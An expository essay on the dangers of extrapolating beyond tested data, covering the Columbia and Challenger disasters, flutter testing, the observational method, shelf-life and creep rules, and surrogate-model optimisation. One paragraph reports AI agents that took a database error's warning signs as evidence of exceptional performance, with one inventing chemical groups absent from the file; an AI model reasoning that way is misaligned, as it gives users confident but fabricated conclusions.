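| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |

The foam was ordinary in shape, density and speed, but 400 times as large as anything in the tests. The formula predicts that, with everything else equal, a cylinder 6 inches wide and 20 inches long will make a hole about 11 times as deep as a test cylinder ⅜ inch wide and 3 inches long. That factor depends entirely on exponents that engineers had checked only on small debris.

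Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. They regarded Crater as cautious because it had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made in the tests. Crater also ignored the stronger, denser layer at the bottom of each tile.

The first reason was another extrapolation, since the engineers knew the direction of Crater's error for debris of up to 3 cubic inches and assumed it would be the same for 1,200 cubic inches. According to the Board, Crater's precision outside its tested limits is unknown. The second reason was sound physics, although it didn't show how much the layer would help.

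The engineers made a second extrapolation for the front edge of the wing, which is made of reinforced carbon panels instead of tiles. Another formula, based on tests in 1984 with a piece of ice 0.875 inches wide and 3.75 inches long, indicated that debris would go through a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. On one possible path, the foam would have hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it wouldn't go through at that angle. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

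Ice is about 24 times as dense as this foam, but the foam had more than 500 times the volume of the test projectile, so it was about 22 times as heavy. Soft foam spreads its force over a wider area, so weight alone doesn't determine the damage. Still, the foam's lower density was no reason to expect less damage.

The shuttle broke apart during its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. That July, investigators fired a 1.67-pound piece of foam at a panel at 777 feet per second, making a hole 16 inches across, the journalist Warwick reported. The damage surprised the testers because an earlier shot had only cracked a panel. In findings published by Spaceflight Now, the Board concluded that foam had damaged the front edge of the left wing and that Crater was inadequate for judging debris damage.

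Engineers had never run tests with large debris because they believed none could hit the shuttle. Yet a log entry written during Columbia's flight described a 26-by-10-inch piece that had damaged a wing tile on an earlier mission. That strike could have prompted new tests. Instead, past foam strikes that hadn't caused a disaster helped reassure managers.

The prediction could also have been checked during the flight with photographs of the wing in orbit. The engineers wanted these because the danger depended on exactly where the foam had struck. Managers declined to request them, and nobody had fully presented the assumptions and uncertainty in the analysis to these managers.

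### Challenger and the O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, a primary one and a backup, were supposed to seal each joint. The temperature at launch was 31°F, while earlier launches had ranged from 53°F to 81°F. Predicting how the O-rings would perform therefore meant extrapolating 22 degrees below data that spanned only 28 degrees.

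Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) of a three-hour conference call the night before the launch. Engineers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, looked at a graph of damaged O-rings against temperature that included only the seven flights with damage. The flight at 53°F had the most damaged rings, three, but a flight at 75°F had two, and the engineers concluded that the graph gave no evidence of a temperature effect. Some of them wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F. In its final recommendation, Thiokol advised launching and described the temperature data as "not conclusive".

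The flights without damage contained information about temperature, but the engineers left them out because they thought otherwise. *Case study*, an online statistics lesson, gives the full record. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be (7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(23 × 22 × 21 × 20), or about 1 in 250.

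Showing that cold matters is easier than estimating the risk at 31°F. In 1988 the National Academies, in *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, fitted a logistic regression, a standard curve for probabilities, to the 23 flights. For joints that had passed a leak check at the highest pressure in use, the probability p that gas erodes a primary O-ring at temperature t is given by

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t.

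This gives 0.03 at 70°F, 0.33 at 53°F and 0.95 at 31°F. The 90% interval at 31°F runs from about 0.5 to 1.0.

Erosion of one ring doesn't destroy a shuttle, so the analysis continued through three further steps.

| Step | Probability at 31°F | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gas erodes the primary ring | 0.95 | curve extended from 53°F |
| Gas gets past the eroded ring | 0.29 | 7 of 24 cases |
| Gas erodes the backup ring | 0.29 | 2 of 7 cases |
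| The eroded backup ring fails | unknown | no failure before Challenger |

If the last probability is 0.25, the chance that at least one of the six joints fails is about 11%, with a 90% interval from 1% to 12%. If the last probability is 1 instead, the same formulas give 39%, with an interval from 4% to 40%. A predictive assessment would have stopped here, because the result is highly sensitive to a number that had never been measured in flight. The National Academies present the calculation only to illustrate a procedure. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated a probability of catastrophic joint failure of at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F.

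The middle two steps also extrapolate implicitly. The analysis used 0.29 at every temperature because the data showed no significant temperature effect. But there were at most a few dozen cases, all from 53°F or above, so the analysis could easily have missed an effect. Thiokol's engineers had warned that cold rings harden and take longer to seal.

Other evidence suggests that the curve may be too steep. The same appendix lists three ground test firings, at 40, 45 and 49°F, that caused no O-ring damage. If the best-fitting curve applied to those motors, which had three joints each, the chance of no erosion in any of them would be below one in a thousand. Either the curve overstates the effect of cold or the ground tests differed from flights in some important way.

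Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, argue that logistic regression is unsuitable for such a large extrapolation. In their model, experts judge how the effect of temperature continues below the observed temperatures. The model gives a separate probability of damage for each assumed strength of the effect, so decision makers can see how the probability depends on that assumption.

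The launch decision didn't require an exact figure. Even a 1% chance of killing the crew was a large risk to take to avoid waiting for warmer weather. All these analysts knew how the flight had ended, which may have influenced their choice of model. The engineers who wanted to wait formed their view without that knowledge.

The errors in the two cases call for different checks. Columbia's engineers could have caught theirs by comparing the size of the foam with Crater's tested range. They could then have treated both the alarming prediction and their reasons for dismissing it as untested. Everyone on the Challenger call already knew that 31°F was colder than any earlier launch, so they needed more than a range check; they needed to ask which flights were missing from the graph. They also treated inconclusive data as permission to launch, when the lack of data at 31°F was a reason to wait.

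## How do engineers act on an extrapolation in stages?

The Challenger launch took the O-rings 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch in one step. In other work, engineers can approach untested conditions gradually. They extrapolate a short way, test the system there, and use the measurements to decide on the next step. This is safe only if problems show warning signs early enough for the engineers to respond.

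### Flight flutter testing

Flutter is a self-reinforcing vibration that can destroy a wing. When a wing bends and twists, it changes the forces that the air exerts on it. At low speeds, these forces help vibrations die away. Above a certain speed, the air adds more energy to the vibration than the structure can absorb.

In the early years of aviation, pilots tested the stability of a new aircraft by flying it to its maximum speed. Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, dates the first formal test to 1935, when the German engineer von Schlippe shook an aircraft at progressively higher speeds and looked for a steep rise in vibration amplitude. German teams used this method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during a test.

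Modern teams measure damping, which describes how fast a vibration dies away. If the structural damping is g, each cycle of a vibration is about e^(−πg) times as large as the one before. At g = 0.03 each cycle is 9% smaller than the last. At zero the vibration continues at the same size, and below zero it grows. The test is a loop:

1. The pilot holds a speed that the team has already cleared.
2. Moving vanes, quick movements of the control surfaces or natural turbulence shake the aircraft, and sensors send the response to the ground.
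3. Engineers estimate the damping of each important type of vibration, such as bending and twisting.
4. They plot damping against speed and extend the trend to the next planned speed.
5. If the predicted damping there is high enough, they clear that speed and the pilot accelerates to it.

The F-14 fighter needed 489 rounds of shaking before its whole range of speeds and altitudes was clear.

This works well when damping falls gradually. Kehoe describes a test of a KC-135 tanker with new wingtips, in which damping declined steadily until the team stopped. On an F-16 carrying a particular set of missiles and fuel tanks, a straight line through the damping values closely predicted where the instability began. But Kehoe calls such extrapolation questionable in general, because damping can follow a curve and an aircraft can become unstable within a few knots. SafeOpt requires a known limit on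 how steeply safety can fall, which flight-test teams don't have for damping.

A test can also miss flutter if it shakes the aircraft too weakly. A Transavia PL12 light aircraft showed no flutter during its tests in 1986, but its rudder and tail booms vibrated violently on a later flight in rough air.

### NASA's test wing

To judge flutter predictions, engineers need to know the speed at which flutter occurs, but teams testing ordinary aircraft try not to reach it. In 2001 NASA therefore mounted an expendable wing, 18 inches long and made mostly of foam and fibreglass, under an F-15 and flew it at increasing speeds until it broke. Flutter occurred at Mach 0.83 and 10,000 feet, or about 460 knots of equivalent airspeed, which is the speed at sea level that would put the same air pressure on the wing.

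Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, used the data to compare five methods. Four rely only on flight measurements:

- The damping method fits a curve to damping against speed and finds where it reaches zero.
- The flutter-margin method does the same with a number that combines the damping and frequency of two types of vibration.
- The envelope method uses the shape of the vibration as it dies away.
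- The turbulence method fits a statistical model to the wing's response to rough air.

The fifth, the flutterometer, combines measurements with a computer model of the wing.

The table shows predicted flutter speeds in feet per second, each from data at a single Mach number. The reference speeds for the two lower Mach numbers come from a model, since the wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8. The last column converts the Mach 0.80 speeds to equivalent airspeed in a standard atmosphere.

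| Method | Mach 0.55 | Mach 0.65 | Mach 0.80 | Mach 0.80, in knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damping | 664 | none | 882 | 495 |
| Flutter margin | none | none | 870 | 461 |
| Envelope | 732 | none | 884 | 501 |
| Turbulence | 591 | 2,867 | 886 | 507 |
| Flutterometer | 652 | 741 | 852 | 413 |
| Reference | 660 | 749 | 871 | 464 |

"None" means the fitted curve gave a negative or imaginary speed. The closeness of the predictions at Mach 0.80 is misleading, because at a fixed Mach number the speed in feet per second changes little with altitude, while the pressure on the wing changes a lot. Three of the four methods based only on flight data predicted speeds about 30 to 45 knots too high, which is the dangerous direction.

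Lind also combined data from different Mach numbers and updated the predictions after each test point. Below 350 knots, the four data-based methods gave scattered predictions or none. At higher speeds they converged on the correct 460 knots, with the damping and flutter-margin methods doing best. The flutterometer settled at about 405 knots almost immediately.

The damping measurements explain the poor early predictions. Lind (2003), in *Flight Testing with the Flutterometer*, reports that the damping of the bending vibration showed no adverse trend until at least 375 knots, about 80% of the flutter speed, so a curve fitted to data from lower speeds had no decline to extrapolate. The bending vibration was also hard to detect at these lower speeds. At the lower Mach numbers, at most two of the three test points gave good data, but fitting a curve required three.

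NASA Tech Briefs (2003) reports that the wing went from stable to unstable in five seconds as the F-15 accelerated slowly from Mach 0.825 to 0.830. About 30% of the wing broke off. Kehoe considers such accelerations between test points the most dangerous part of flutter testing, because engineers watch the raw sensor signals but don't calculate damping until the aircraft is steady again.

### A cautious model for the early steps

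The flutterometer could give a useful estimate before damping fell because its model already described how the wing's stiffness and mass interact with the air. At each test point, the program compared the model's predicted vibrations with the measured ones and allowed for larger errors in the model until its range of predictions covered the data. At one early point, it allowed errors of 4% in stiffness, 2% in the aerodynamic forces and 73% in structural damping. The program then found the lowest speed at which any version of the model within those limits would flutter. This reduced the estimate from 445 knots to 405.

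The result was safe partly because the original model already underestimated the flutter speed, predicting 445 knots when the true speed was 460. Lind acknowledges this and recommends testing the program with a model that does not underestimate it. The flutterometer's predictions also did not improve with better data, because NASA allowed its error limits to grow but never to shrink.

Lind suggests relying on the cautious estimate at first and giving more weight to the damping data as the aircraft approaches that estimate. Newer methods are designed to combine the two sources throughout. In *A Co-Kriging-Based Flutter Boundary Prediction Method Integrating Aeroelastic Models with Flight Test*, Chao, Wu and Yang use a method related to the Gaussian process to learn how a large set of model calculations differs from a few flight measurements. In preliminary results for one aircraft, its predictions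 were more accurate than those from the damping trend or the model alone. They note that extending the damping trend is still the most common method.

*AC 25.629-1C*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, recommends that calculations for airliners show no flutter below 1.15 times the design dive speed, the highest speed for which engineers design the aircraft. A wing that flutters at 460 knots could therefore have a dive speed of at most 400. Flight tests go only to about the dive speed. If they don't show a clear damping trend on the way, the team should add test points until it is confident that there is no adverse trend. The last 15% is still an extrapolation, but nobody has to fly that fast to use the aircraft.

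### The observational method

Engineers who dig tunnels and foundations also work in stages, because a few boreholes can't show exactly what the ground is like. Designing for the worst conditions is often expensive. In 1969 the American engineer Ralph Peck set out an alternative, the observational method, in eight steps. *The Observational Method*, by O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, reprints them.

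Under Peck's method, engineers investigate the site and identify the most probable conditions and the worst that the evidence allows. They design for the most probable. Before construction, they choose what to measure as the work proceeds, calculate what the measurements should be under both sets of conditions, and decide how to change the design for every foreseeable deviation. During construction, they compare the measurements with the predictions and make the planned changes if necessary. The design is therefore a provisional hypothesis, and the engineers have already decided how to test it and when to abandon it. Peck thought that engineers who skipped this advance planning would be following the method in name only.

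O'Brien and colleagues recommend starting with a more cautious design than Peck recommended. Geologists, structural engineers and building owners often disagree about which conditions are most probable, and a design based on the most probable conditions may leave little margin for error. Engineers can instead start with conventional assumptions and remove supports or combine stages when measurements show this is safe. Most changes then save money, and few are emergency repairs.

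Eurocode 7, the European standard for ground engineering, has explicitly allowed the method since 2004. Schweckendiek and Korff, in *2nd generation of Eurocode 7*, explain that the 2024 version puts it on the same level as ordinary safety calculations. Engineers must now prepare a range of designs that covers all foreseeable ground behaviour, and show that each is safe against collapse and excessive movement. They also need monitoring and contingency plans, and must switch to another prepared design if the structure's behaviour requires it. The new Eurocodes are due to replace the old ones fully by 2028.

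### Two excavations for High Speed 2

The builders of High Speed 2, a British railway, used the method for the western entrance of the Bromford Tunnel near Birmingham. In *Application of the Observational Method on High Speed Two retaining structures*, Liew, Wride and colleagues describe a pit 60 metres long and up to 22 metres deep, with concrete walls 1.2 metres thick. The original design included temporary steel props to stop the walls from moving inwards. At the tunnel's other end, the walls had moved less than expected. Calculations from that movement suggested that the deeper mudstone was two to three times as stiff as the design assumed. The design's estimate was probably too low because drilling had damaged the samples.

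The team divided the excavation into stages with five checkpoints and set two trigger values for wall movement at each. The amber trigger rose from 5 mm at the first checkpoint to 15 mm at the last, and the red trigger from 12 mm to 23 mm. Below amber, work could continue without the props. Between amber and red, the team would take readings more often, and work could continue without them only if the movement was slow enough and other instruments showed no adverse trend. Above red, the team would install props or lay 300 mm of structural concrete across the whole floor of the pit, unless everyone agreed that the walls were unlikely to reach their limit. It planned to have the concrete in place within 24 hours of reaching the new depth.

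Sensors in the walls took readings every hour. At each checkpoint, engineers updated their model with the measurements, predicted the movement in the next stage and discussed the result with the client, the contractor and an independent checker. The largest movement at the last checkpoint was about 10 mm, and the team never needed the temporary props.

Another High Speed 2 excavation, for a station in London, went less smoothly. In *Effective Implementation of the Observational Method for the HS2 Old Oak Common*, Angelino, Sharratt and Hardy report that the contractor wanted to omit a level of props because the deepest part of the work would take only 79 days. It took about 150. The clay kept moving by 0.5 to 1 mm a month, and at one sensor the wall moved further than the most probable prediction. The estimated forces in the wall also rose gradually towards the red trigger. The team decided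 that casting the concrete floor, which would support the wall, would be quicker than installing the props. The forces stayed within the wall's capacity. The original prediction had assumed a certain duration as well as a certain kind of ground, so it did not cover the delayed work.

The Old Oak Common team also reset several sensors to zero because it judged that early drifts and sudden jumps in the readings weren't real movement. Some readings followed the temperature, so the team may have been right. But resetting a sensor can hide a real problem, so a team should ask someone independent to check such corrections.

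### When there is too little warning

Under the 2024 Eurocode, engineers must not use the observational method if monitoring can't detect a failure as it begins. O'Brien and colleagues add that there must be time to respond. In symbols, the method requires

t_detect + t_decide + t_act < t_fail,

where the first three terms are the times needed to detect a problem, decide what to do and do it, and t_fail is the time from the first detectable sign to failure. This has to be true in the worst credible conditions as well as the expected ones. The method is also unsuitable if the contract or the approval process prevents changes to the design during construction.

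O'Brien and colleagues give three examples where engineers couldn't use the method safely:

- At Heathrow's Terminal 5, the lining of some tunnels could have collapsed suddenly if nearby digging had reduced the pressure on it, and engineers couldn't reliably measure the force in the lining.
- At Limehouse Basin in London, a trial indicated that a temporary wall might fail within seven days, which was too soon for the countermeasures.
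- In a multi-storey car park near tunnelling work at Heathrow, concrete columns cracked quickly after only 5 to 10 mm of movement, although two similar car parks were undamaged by larger movements.

The car park's unusual combination of stiff columns and separate foundations made it fragile. Nobody had anticipated this, so engineers would have had no reason to set the trigger low enough.

Sometimes engineers can find out whether a support is necessary without removing it. Engineers on the Limehouse Link road tunnel disagreed about whether a retaining wall needed props halfway up. O'Brien, Liew and colleagues describe in *The Art of Achieving Agreement to use the Observational Method* how the team installed the props in a trial section but left a 25 mm gap at one end of each. If the wall had moved that far, the props would have caught it. The gap never closed, so the team knew the props were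 unnecessary.

Flight-test teams may have only seconds to respond once flutter begins, so they have to stop well before the predicted boundary. The builders at Bromford, by contrast, could wait for the walls to reach a trigger value. Automated design systems also limit the size of each step, using what engineers call trust regions.

Published reports on the observational method are encouraging but probably one-sided, because many come from companies that used it successfully. O'Brien and colleagues mention flawed applications that led to failures, and Schweckendiek and Korff call for engineers to publish failed cases too.

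### Shelf life of medicines

Some extrapolations are about the future, and the only way to test them directly is to wait. A company that wants to sell a medicine with a two-year shelf life may have only one year of measurements. Regulators allow it to extrapolate, but only for a limited time beyond its data.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and manufacturers, set out the limits in its 2003 guideline Q1E. Companies test samples stored under normal conditions and others stored for six months under accelerated conditions, usually 40 °C and 75% humidity. The table gives the longest shelf life they can propose for a medicine kept at room temperature if their analysis and other evidence support it.

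| Result of the faster tests | Longest shelf life |
|---|---|
| No significant change at 40 °C | twice the period of normal storage data, and at most 12 months beyond it |
| Significant change at 40 °C but not at 30 °C | 1.5 times that period, and at most 6 months beyond it |
| Significant change at 30 °C | no extrapolation |

A 5% loss of the active ingredient counts as a significant change. The shelf life of medicines stored in a freezer must be based on data collected at their normal storage temperature.

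Suppose a company measures three similar batches at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. The active ingredient starts at 100% of the stated amount and falls by 0.15 percentage points a month, with a scatter of 0.5 points. It must stay above 95%. The fitted line reaches 95% after 33 months, but under the guideline the company must use the line's lower 95% confidence limit, which reaches 95% after about 26 months. Because the company has only 12 months of data, the longest shelf life it can propose is 24 months.

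The confidence limit is valid only if the medicine keeps breaking down at the same rate. The 12-month cap limits how far the company can rely on that assumption. The cap is a crude safeguard because it doesn't depend on how well chemists understand the reaction.

The company must also continue testing under normal conditions until the end of the proposed shelf life. If the medicine deteriorates faster than predicted, the company can shorten the shelf life or recall affected batches. The tests started before patients received the medicine, so the company usually finds a problem before the batches on sale reach the same age.

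In April 2025 ICH published a draft guideline, Q1, that merges its separate documents on stability. For ordinary synthetic drugs, the draft keeps the existing limit on extrapolated shelf life, which is twice the period covered by the data and no more than 12 months beyond it. It also adds an annex on more elaborate stability models. A company using such a model has to justify its assumptions and check its predictions against continuing measurements.

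### Creep strength of steel

Under a steady load at high temperature, metal slowly stretches and eventually breaks, a process called creep. Engineers often design steam pipes for power stations using the stress that would break the steel after 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Manufacturers can't wait that long before selling a new steel, so they test it at higher stresses or temperatures, where it breaks sooner.

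A common way to convert results between temperatures is the Larson–Miller parameter,

P = T × (C + log₁₀ t),

where T is the temperature in kelvins, t is the time to rupture in hours and C is a constant, often about 20. At a given stress, the method assumes that P is the same at every temperature. Suppose a sample breaks after 4,400 hours at 650 °C. With C = 20, the formula predicts that it would have lasted about 100,000 hours at 600 °C. With C = 30, it predicts about 370,000 hours. Engineers can estimate C from tests at several temperatures, but C may be different in long tests if the steel weakens in another way.

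The European Creep Collaborative Committee, which assesses test results for European standards, generally limits extrapolation to three times the duration of the longest tests. A 100,000-hour rating requires tests of about 33,000 hours, or nearly four years. The limit is a ratio because creep data usually follow smoother curves when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, as scaling laws do when computation is plotted that way.

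Longer tests can still lower a rating. Grade 92 is a 9% chromium steel developed for hotter, more efficient power stations. In 1999 the committee estimated that it could withstand 123 megapascals at 600 °C for 100,000 hours. In 2005, using longer tests, the committee lowered that estimate by about 8%, to 113 megapascals.

The cut is serious because even a small increase in stress greatly shortens a pipe's life. If the time to rupture falls with the tenth power of stress, which is plausible for such steels, a pipe loaded to 123 megapascals would last about 43,000 hours instead of 100,000. Pipes designed with the old figure had less margin than their designers thought, though they were not necessarily about to break, because designers divide the rated strength by a safety factor.

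Steels of this type get much of their strength from fine particles and a fine internal structure that hinder deformation. Over tens of thousands of hours at high temperature, the particles grow coarser and the structure softens, so the steel can weaken faster than short tests suggest. A threefold limit doesn't rule this out, because the change may begin after the longest test ends. Laboratories therefore keep some samples under load for many years after the steel goes into service, and operators inspect pipes for early signs of creep damage.

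## What goes wrong when a system searches for the best predicted design?

When tests are slow or expensive, such as those that keep steel samples under load for years, engineers increasingly rely on a surrogate model, an inexpensive learned model used in place of the experiment or full simulation (the true evaluation). A surrogate can score millions of possible designs while a laboratory tests one. In surrogate-driven design, a system searches for the design with the highest predicted score and proposes it. Engineers use this method to look for catalysts, proteins, materials and neural-network architectures.

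Searching makes a surrogate's errors more harmful. A prediction can be high because the design is good or because the surrogate overestimates it, and a search for high predictions favours both kinds of design.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In the paper's simplest example, an agent chooses among three options that are all worth exactly 0. The agent's estimates are right on average, with independent bell-curve errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the agent expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. Choosing the highest estimate creates this bias, even though each estimate is unbiased before the choice.

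The disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then usually the best one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results on this point, but the pattern stayed the same.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, worked out how the effect grows with the number of candidates, N. Suppose the errors average zero and large ones are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The top-ranked candidate's average overestimate is then at most

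2σ√(ln N),

and their appendix gives a tighter limit of σ√(2 ln(N + 1)). The errors need not be independent. They also prove a lower bound for a case where all candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The average overestimate is then at least

(1 − 1/e) × σ × z,

where z is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability 1/N. The table gives these bounds for σ = 1, with the exact average for the equal-candidates case.

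| Candidates | Lower bound | Exact average | Tighter upper bound | Simpler upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.54 | 2.19 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.95 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 5.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.00 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 7.43 |

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates but in direct proportion to σ. Going from a thousand candidates to a million makes it 50% larger, while doubling the errors doubles it.

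Real candidates aren't all equally good, so searching still helps. If the true values also follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the top-ranked of 1,000 candidates has a predicted value about 4.6 above the average and a true value about 2.3 above it, or half the predicted gain.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the average for options of that kind. Here the right correction halves every estimate's distance from the average, which removes the disappointment without changing the ranking. The ranking can change if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. An estimate of 5 with a standard error of 1 shrinks to 4.0, while an estimate of 6 with a standard error of 3 shrinks to 1.8. To make this correction, the agent has to know how large the errors are, and it usually doesn't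 know this for options far from its data.

### Accuracy doesn't guarantee a good choice

Developers often judge a surrogate by its R², where 1 means perfect predictions. But what matters in a search is regret, the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the candidate the surrogate ranks first. Ma and Zhao proved that a surrogate's R² can be as close to 1 as you like while it still leads the search to the worst possible choice.

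Their proof is a simple construction. Suppose 500 candidates are worth 1 and another 500 are worth 0. The surrogate predicts 999 of them exactly but predicts 1.1 for one that is worth 0. Its R² is 0.995, and with a million candidates split the same way it would be 0.999995. In both cases the search picks the worthless candidate. A surrogate that predicts 0 and 10 for two candidates worth 0 and 1 has an R² of −161 but still leads the search to the better one.

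The example is artificial, so Ma and Zhao also measured how accuracy relates to regret in practice. They used two tasks on choosing settings for a learning method and one on choosing among 15,625 neural-network architectures, and they knew the true value of every candidate. They trained 432 surrogates and had each repeatedly pick the best of 100 random candidates. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a higher R² always went with lower regret. On the settings tasks the correlation was between 0.59 and 0.80, so R² was a fair guide. On the architecture task it was 0.38 when the training data were representative and 0.33 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.54) when they came only from the worse half.

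How often a surrogate overestimates random candidates can be a misleading guide to how often it overestimates the ones it selects. Two surrogates of the same type, trained the same way, each substantially overestimated about 25% of random candidates. When each was used to choose from 1,000 candidates, one never selected a substantially overestimated candidate and the other always did, because only the second ranked such candidates near the top.

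*Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) reports that a few bad records had the same effect when AI agents searched a shared database. The agents chose a top material that was a database error. At least ten agents recorded warning signs, such as bare copper atoms and an unusually large share of empty space, but took them as reasons for the material's exceptional performance. One agent calculated that the four copper atoms had a total charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that weren't in the file. Of the database's 406 entries with inconsistent charges, only six had enough false empty space to distort the search.

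### When the search leaves the data

The optimizer's curse can occur even when every candidate lies among the observed data. Searching regions without data adds a further problem, because errors there can be much larger and can all be in the same direction.

Suppose a farm has tried 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of fertiliser, and the extra yield follows 20x − x². The results are 0, 19, 36, 51 and 64. The best straight line through them is 16x + 2, which has an R² of 0.995 and is within 2 of every result. If the system may choose any dose up to 20, it chooses 20 and predicts an extra yield of 322. The true extra yield at that dose is 0, and the best dose would have been 10, with an extra yield of 100. Repeating the measurements would not help, because they contain no noise.

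The two problems can also combine. Suppose a system compares 1,000 equally good designs using unbiased predictions. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the 990 designs near its data and 10 for the 10 designs far from it. One of the 10 distant designs, where the surrogate is least reliable, will have the highest prediction about 99% of the time.

How far a surrogate can overestimate there depends on its inductive bias. Methods that average recorded values, such as random forests, can't predict a result better than the best in their data. In one of Ma and Zhao's settings tasks, these methods substantially overestimated up to a third of random candidates, but almost never the one they ranked first out of many. Linear surrogates have no such limit, and on the architectures they substantially overestimated their top-ranked candidate 95% of the time when choosing from 100 and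 every time when choosing from 1,000.

### Offline optimisation

The farm could find its mistake by trying 20 units on one plot. In offline optimisation, the agent has only a fixed set of past designs and results, and must propose new designs without testing any along the way. This is useful when tests are costly or dangerous.

The usual method is to fit a surrogate h, start from a good recorded design, and repeatedly change it in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest:

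xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η × ∇h(xₜ),

where ∇h is the slope of the surrogate and η sets the size of each step. Each step relies on the slope at the point the previous step reached. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, point out that errors therefore accumulate as the search moves away from the data.

A common remedy is a conservative model, which lowers its predictions far from the data. *ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that penalise high predictions for designs unlike the recorded ones. In the fertiliser example, the agent could subtract λ(x − 4)² from the prediction for any dose x above 4. The result depends on λ, the strength of the penalty.

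| λ | Dose chosen | True extra yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 96 |
| 4 | 6 | 84 |
| very large | 4 | 64 |

If the penalty is too weak, the agent makes the original mistake, and if it is too strong, the agent recommends the best dose the farm has already tried. The right strength depends on how the yield behaves above 4 units, which the agent doesn't know.

Conservative training also gives uneven results. Ma and Zhao trained surrogates to predict a value low enough that the true value should exceed it 80% of the time. On one task, they trained two surrogates the same way and used each to choose from 100 candidates. One still substantially overestimated the chosen candidate in 30% of searches, while the other did well.

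### When a fixed data set is enough

Some problems are impossible to solve offline even though a surrogate can learn them well on average. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several proofs of this by Balkanski and co-workers. One covers problems such as placing a fixed number of clinics to reach as many people as possible. If an agent can look up how many people any set of sites would reach, it can get at least 63% of the maximum by repeatedly adding the site that reaches the most new people. An agent can also learn from random examples to predict the reach of nearly every set of sites. Yet no algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the maximum from such examples unless their number grows faster than any power of the problem's size. This is because the best choice depends on details that random examples almost never reveal.

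A similar result holds for some convex functions, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. When these functions have values between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum. These proofs use problems designed to be hard, so they rule out a general guarantee but not success on a particular task.

Qian and colleagues also prove that for several kinds of problem, including convex ones that an agent solves by stepping downhill, the surrogate needs to be accurate only at the points the search visits, a much weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere. But those points depend on the surrogate, and the agent can't confirm that the surrogate is accurate there without true evaluations.

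Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* that a surrogate should learn to rank designs instead of predicting their values, because the search uses only the order. Ma and Zhao made this precise by proving that a surrogate's choice from any set of candidates is within ε of the best if and only if it never reverses the order of two candidates whose true values differ by more than ε.

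Lyu and colleagues compare two upper bounds on how often a surrogate ranks a clearly worse design above a nearly optimal one. The bound for ordinary training multiplies the average squared error by 8 and divides it by the square of the smallest gap in value between the two groups of designs. With a gap of 0.1, the combined factor is 800, so even a small error makes the bound useless. The bound for training on rankings has no such factor. This is a good argument for training on rankings when the gap is small, but a smaller upper bound doesn't prove the method makes fewer mistakes.

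Their experiments give more direct support. Their method compares designs from the top 20% of the data with the rest. On five tasks from Design-Bench, a standard set of tests for offline optimisation, its average rank was 1.6 among seven recent methods, and an earlier ranking method came second with 2.6. However, the ranks are based on the best true value among 128 proposed designs, so an engineer who could test only one might do much worse. Qian and colleagues and Dao and colleagues each report that their own method came first on Design-Bench, so these comparisons are weak evidence about which method to choose.

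Learning to rank designs doesn't solve the problem of extrapolation. The straight line in the fertiliser example ranks all five tested doses correctly and still leads the agent to choose 20 units. The bound for rankings includes a term that grows with the distance between the data and the best designs. Lyu and colleagues compared three methods on a standard test function with three peaks, and all three ranked designs less reliably farther from the data.

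Lyu and colleagues conclude that no offline method can avoid excessive optimism when the best designs are far enough from the data. Their proof supports a weaker claim, since an upper bound that grows with distance shows only where the guarantee stops being useful. A method with the right inductive bias could still succeed there, as a quadratic curve would for the fertiliser. Fadhel and colleagues try to supply such a bias by training on artificial functions that resemble the data, as do Dao and colleagues. This helps only if the true function continues beyond the data as the artificial ones do.

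### Offline reinforcement learning

An agent that learns from records of past decisions faces the same difficulty at every step. Suppose it learns how to dose patients from hospital records. For each state s (a patient's condition) and action a (a dose), it estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect from then on. A common learning rule sets

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all possible next actions a′, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

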